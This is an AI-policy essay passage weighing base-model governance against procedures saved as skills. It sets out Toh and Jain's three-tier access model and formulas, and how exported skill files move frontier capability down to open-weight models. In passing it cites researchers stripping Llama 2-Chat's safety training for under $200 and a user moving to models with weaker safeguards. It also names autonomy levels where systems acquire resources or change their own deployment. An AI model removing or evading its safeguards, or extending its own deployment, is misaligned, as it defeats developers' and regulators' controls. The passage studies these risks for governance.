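Resilience takes time and money, and some harms don't involve a supplier who could refuse an order. In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent is fixing vulnerable software, which helps more against procedures that exploit one known flaw than against general methods.

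### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider an objection to their whole approach: if scaffolds and extra computation can only achieve what the base model allows, governing the base model may still be enough. Many of the best-known systems gains, including Big Sleep's, support this objection because they came from models at or near the frontier.

They reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if frontier models remain the most capable. They want the other layers to complement rules about models, not replace them, and expect those rules to achieve relatively less as gains from outside the model grow.

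According to this reply, the base model limits what a skill can do, but that limit doesn't keep dangerous abilities in a few hands. The objection is therefore strongest when open-weight models are too weak to follow a procedure, and it weakens as they improve.

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* gives some evidence on how strong a model must be to benefit from a skill. It reports results on 103 harmless task-skill pairs, selected because the skills helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. On these pairs, frontier models gained 29.2 percentage points on average and weak models gained 1.2. The average gain was still 27 points when mid-level models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, were counted with the frontier ones. An open-weight model may therefore only need to reach the middle group to use many of these skills well.

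The study chose pairs that showed a difference between strong and weak models, so those pairs exaggerate it. Across all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by strength. After Kimi K3 rewrote the skill files for weak models, those models' average score on the 103 pairs rose from 29.4% to 38.7%. The base model matters a great deal, but testing only one version of a skill can make a model look more limited than it is.

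Critics could also say that the new layers are premature or unworkable. Goemans and colleagues accept that some may fail, but argue that waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. Their argument is a reason to study the layers now, but it doesn't show that any of them would stop someone from using an exported file.

### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

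*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, concentrates on who may use a system. Existing access programmes let each company choose its own conditions. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to set them instead. Their central principle is that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for serious harm increase. They propose three tiers:

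| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and AI literacy | Research, development and experiments | The most capable and consequential work |
| Access | Broad, including anonymous use | Registration and identity checks that become stricter with capability | Vetted organisations and purposes |
| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Closed |
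| Records | None required | Identified users and recorded use | Identity, logs and provenance |

Their case for closing frontier weights rests on three claims:

1. A developer keeps its controls over a model that it hosts, but loses them over any copy that someone downloads.
2. Safety tests on a published model don't cover the versions that other people make from it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computation.
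3. The harm an uncontrolled copy can do increases with its capability, its autonomy and the consequences of its work.

They think the benefits of openness outweigh these risks for a weak teaching model, but not for a frontier model, so they think its weights should stay closed.

A regulator would assess each system on four scales and assign it to the highest tier that any of them indicates:

```
tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier,
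           domain-consequence tier, usage/safety tier)
```

A system with moderate capability would belong in Tier 3 if it controlled critical infrastructure. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers direct requests, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

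Toh and Jain also express the limit on access as a formula:

```
X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)
```

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). B is the widest access a regulator should permit. It falls or stays the same as capability (C), autonomy (A) or domain consequences (D) increase, and rises or stays the same as a system demonstrates more safety (S). B reaches zero at a separate capability ceiling, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. The formula makes the principle precise, but Toh and Jain give no numerical values for B, so a regulator can't yet use it to decide how many people should have access to a particular model.

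### Procedures that cross the tiers

Toh and Jain discuss leaked weights, modified models and agents built on them, but not procedures that users keep after their access ends. They mention distillation only as a possible way to make small models for teaching.

Suppose a vetted engineer uses a Tier 3 model to work out a procedure for operating part of a power grid, then saves it as a skill. A colleague later loads the skill into a Tier 2 model with open weights. Toh and Jain's rule would put the combination in Tier 3, because the skill specialises the model for critical infrastructure. But the weights haven't changed and nobody has released a new model, so nothing would prompt a regulator to assess the combination.

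Toh and Jain's argument about modified models applies here. A safety test of the Tier 2 model is weak evidence of what it can do with a procedure that someone adds later. Keeping the Tier 3 weights closed doesn't solve this, because the agent that needs reassessing runs on weights that are already public.

Skill export also weakens one of the benefits they expect from tiers. They say that tiers compartmentalise failures, so a safety failure in a Tier 1 system doesn't give anyone Tier 3 capability. That is still true of the failure itself, but an exported file can carry part of a Tier 3 model's work down to a lower tier even if both models work as intended.

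The problem also appears in a more detailed version of their formula, where a regulator sets a maximum acceptable risk and permits the widest access that stays within it. The risk estimate includes the strength of control, which depends on measures such as logging, revocation and patching. These measures may be strong for the hosted model but almost useless for a file on someone else's computer. To account for skill export, the regulator would also have to estimate how much capability leaves the model in files and how far those files spread.

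A regulator could add a safety buffer by placing open-weight models in a higher tier than their test results suggest, to allow for skills that people might add later. But the right size would be hard to choose. In SkillsBench, gains from skills varied widely between models, and an open-weight model gained the most. A buffer large enough to cover that gain might restrict many models that would never become dangerous. SkillsBench's tasks are also harmless, so a regulator couldn't use them to work out how large the buffer should be for dangerous work.

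Toh and Jain could add a rule on saved procedures to Tier 3, such as requiring users to get permission before sharing a file with anyone outside the tier. An honest organisation could follow such a rule, and a regulator could apply it to every company's frontier models. But it would slow the spread of useful defensive methods, which is why Anthropic lets its partners share theirs.

### Fewer exporters and closed weights

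Even without such a rule, strict tiers reduce the number of people who can export a procedure. If each of N users has the same small chance p of letting a sensitive file escape, and their behaviour is independent, then:

```
chance that at least one file escapes = 1 − (1 − p)^N
```

If p is 0.1%, an invented value, the chance is about 5% for 50 users, 18% for 200 and 99% for 5,000. Real users aren't independent, because colleagues share files and follow the same policies, and careful vetting might lower p as well as N. The calculation still shows why a small programme can be much safer than a large one even if neither controls what users save.

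That protection has limits. The formula gives the chance of one escape, and one may be enough, because the number of people in Tier 3 no longer matters for a procedure once its file is public.

Tier 3's identity checks and logs could discourage careless file sharing. If a dangerous procedure turned up in public, investigators could search the logs for sessions in which someone had worked on it. They might not find a clear match, especially if several people had developed similar methods, and the file would already have spread. But users who know that an organisation can trace their work have more reason to protect it.

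Common rules would also make it harder for users to switch to models with weaker safeguards, which no company can prevent alone. If every frontier developer had to meet the same Tier 3 conditions, a user who ran into strict safeguards, as Zhipu did with Claude Fable, would have fewer such models to turn to. Toh and Jain admit that this would require cooperation between countries and that some developers will publish powerful weights anyway.

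Closed weights also provide protection, because the developer keeps the model's ability to handle unfamiliar cases, along with everything else that nobody has saved. Someone who has only a saved procedure depends on the receiving model to adapt it, which a weak model may be unable to do.

Keeping a model's weights closed offers the most protection when the work keeps changing. A procedure for one version of a program may fail after an update, and whoever holds it would then need a model that can work out what changed. A procedure for work that rarely changes could stay useful for years, and closed weights would do little to limit its use once an open-weight model could follow it.

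Strict tiers have a drawback even where they work. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, which they hope to limit through broad access to Tier 2 and access to Tier 3 for vetted researchers and auditors. Restriction is hardest to justify for work that open-weight models can learn to do about as well by themselves, as they mostly could in WikiSkill's harmless tests. Without a similar comparison for dangerous work, a regulator can't tell where the benefits of strict access outweigh this drawback.
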